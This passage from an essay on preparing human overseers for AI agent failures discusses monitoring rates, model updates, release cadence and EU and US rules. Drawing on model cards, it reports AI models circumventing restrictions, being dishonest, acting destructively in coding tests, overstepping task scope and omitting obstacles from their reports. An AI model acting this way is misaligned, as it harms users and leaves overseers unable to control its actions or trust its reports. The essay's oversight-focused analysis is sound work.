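*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic's automated monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its completions (single responses) and being clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002%.

An overseer who read 200 completions a day would see a circumvented restriction at most about once every 50 working days, and a clear case of dishonesty about once every 2,500 working days, or ten years. These failures are too rare for anyone to learn to recognise them from experience. Over two months, drivers forgot the limits of cruise control that they did not encounter.

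The rates are higher when counted per task, because an agent may need 100 completions for a single task. If each completion had a 0.01% chance of containing a circumvention, and these chances were independent, about 1% of such tasks would contain one. Catalogues should therefore give rates per task or per document, depending on which the overseer approves.

The same notes also include a test of destructive behaviour in coding. When Anthropic ran it with the beginning of the model's response already written for it, Mythos Preview acted destructively in 18–25% of cases. The test and monitoring figures aren't directly comparable, because destroying data and circumventing restrictions are different failures. Still, an entry that quoted only the test would give a very different impression from one that quoted only the monitoring.

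For failures this rare, a program has to do most of the searching. OpenAI says that when it uses GPT-6 Astra internally, automated monitoring alerts people who can stop the work. These people mostly judge cases the monitor has flagged. Training them on examples from tests could prepare them for alarms, including false ones. It would do little about failures that set off no alarm, because nobody would be looking at those cases.

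### Updates that break what overseers have learned

In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues found that updating an AI model can make a team of person and AI less accurate even when the model itself becomes more accurate. This happens when the new version fails on cases that the old one got right, because people have learned to trust the AI on those cases.

They measure this with a compatibility score:

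compatibility = (cases that both versions get right) ÷ (cases that the old version got right)

A compatibility score of 1 means that the update introduced no new errors. Suppose the old version gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, and the new one gets 930 right but fails on 40 of the original 900. Compatibility is then 860 ÷ 900, or about 0.96, even though 40 of the new version's 70 errors are new. If a catalogue described every error of the old version, the update would reduce its coverage from 1 to 30 ÷ 70, or about 0.43, and the overseers would still believe it was complete.

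Bansal and colleagues tested ordinary retraining on predicting reoffending, hospital deaths and credit risk, and found that it did not produce compatible updates. They proposed penalizing the new version during training for each error on a case that the old version got right. A larger penalty makes the update more compatible but can make it less accurate overall.

Such a score is harder to calculate for a model that writes reports or runs code, because that work is seldom simply right or wrong. But the GPT models of late 2026 seem to show the same pattern. GPT-6 Astra stopped overstepping its scope in the test where GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 48% of cases. GPT-6.2 then omitted obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra. An overseer trained only on GPT-5.6 Sol would be looking for overstepped scope, which had become rarer, and would miss the omitted obstacles, which had become more common.

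OpenAI's releases came quickly that autumn:

| Date in 2026 | Publication | Days since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra card | |
| 22 September | Appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 19 |
| 7 October | OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update | 15 |
| 26 October | OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on GPT-6.1 Terra | 19 |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 card | 22 |

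These are versions of more than one model. Someone who used only Astra would have had 75 days between GPT-6 and GPT-6.2. Anthropic's intervals were similar. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is dated 9 June, and its *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 followed 84 days later, on 1 September. Version 5.2 was out by mid-November. An employer who took six weeks to measure a model's failures, write the lessons and train everyone would have about a month to benefit before the next version.

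Developers also revise the cards after publishing them. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on a health test because it had misconfigured the earlier run, and noted that it had updated some of the alignment tests. Anthropic corrected its June card two days after publishing it. A catalogue should therefore record both the model version and the date its author read the card.

Some entries stay useful longer than others. Advice such as "Compare the failed steps with the report" applies to any agent, but a comparison such as "GPT-6.2 does this more than GPT-6" is out of date at the next release. A course could teach the checks once and keep the failure rates on a page that someone revises after each update. When a release adds a failure that needs a new check, a short exercise on that failure would be quicker to prepare than a new course. OpenAI reran GPT-6 Astra on the updated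 alignment tests, which helps with such revisions because readers can compare it with later models on the same tests.

### Legal duties to inform and train

The EU's AI Act requires information about failures to pass from the developer to the overseer in several steps. Under Article 53, developers of general-purpose models must document the models' capabilities and limitations for the companies that build on them. If such a company makes a high-risk system, such as some medical devices, it must inform overseers about the system's limits under Articles 13 and 14. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An amendment of July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

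The Act does not specifically require a description of the visible sign of each failure. A hospital that buys a system built on a general-purpose model may also get a third-hand account of how the system fails, because the supplier's instructions will draw on documentation that the model's developer wrote for many different uses. The supplier is better placed than the hospital or the developer to measure how the finished product fails.

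In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration published draft guidance recommending that the labelling of AI-enabled medical devices describe their performance and known limitations in plain language. The agency offered a model card as one optional format. Under separate guidance from December 2024, manufacturers can agree certain updates with the agency in advance, and the agency recommends that they revise the labelling when they make the changes. Hospitals could use those revisions to decide which entries in their catalogues to test again.
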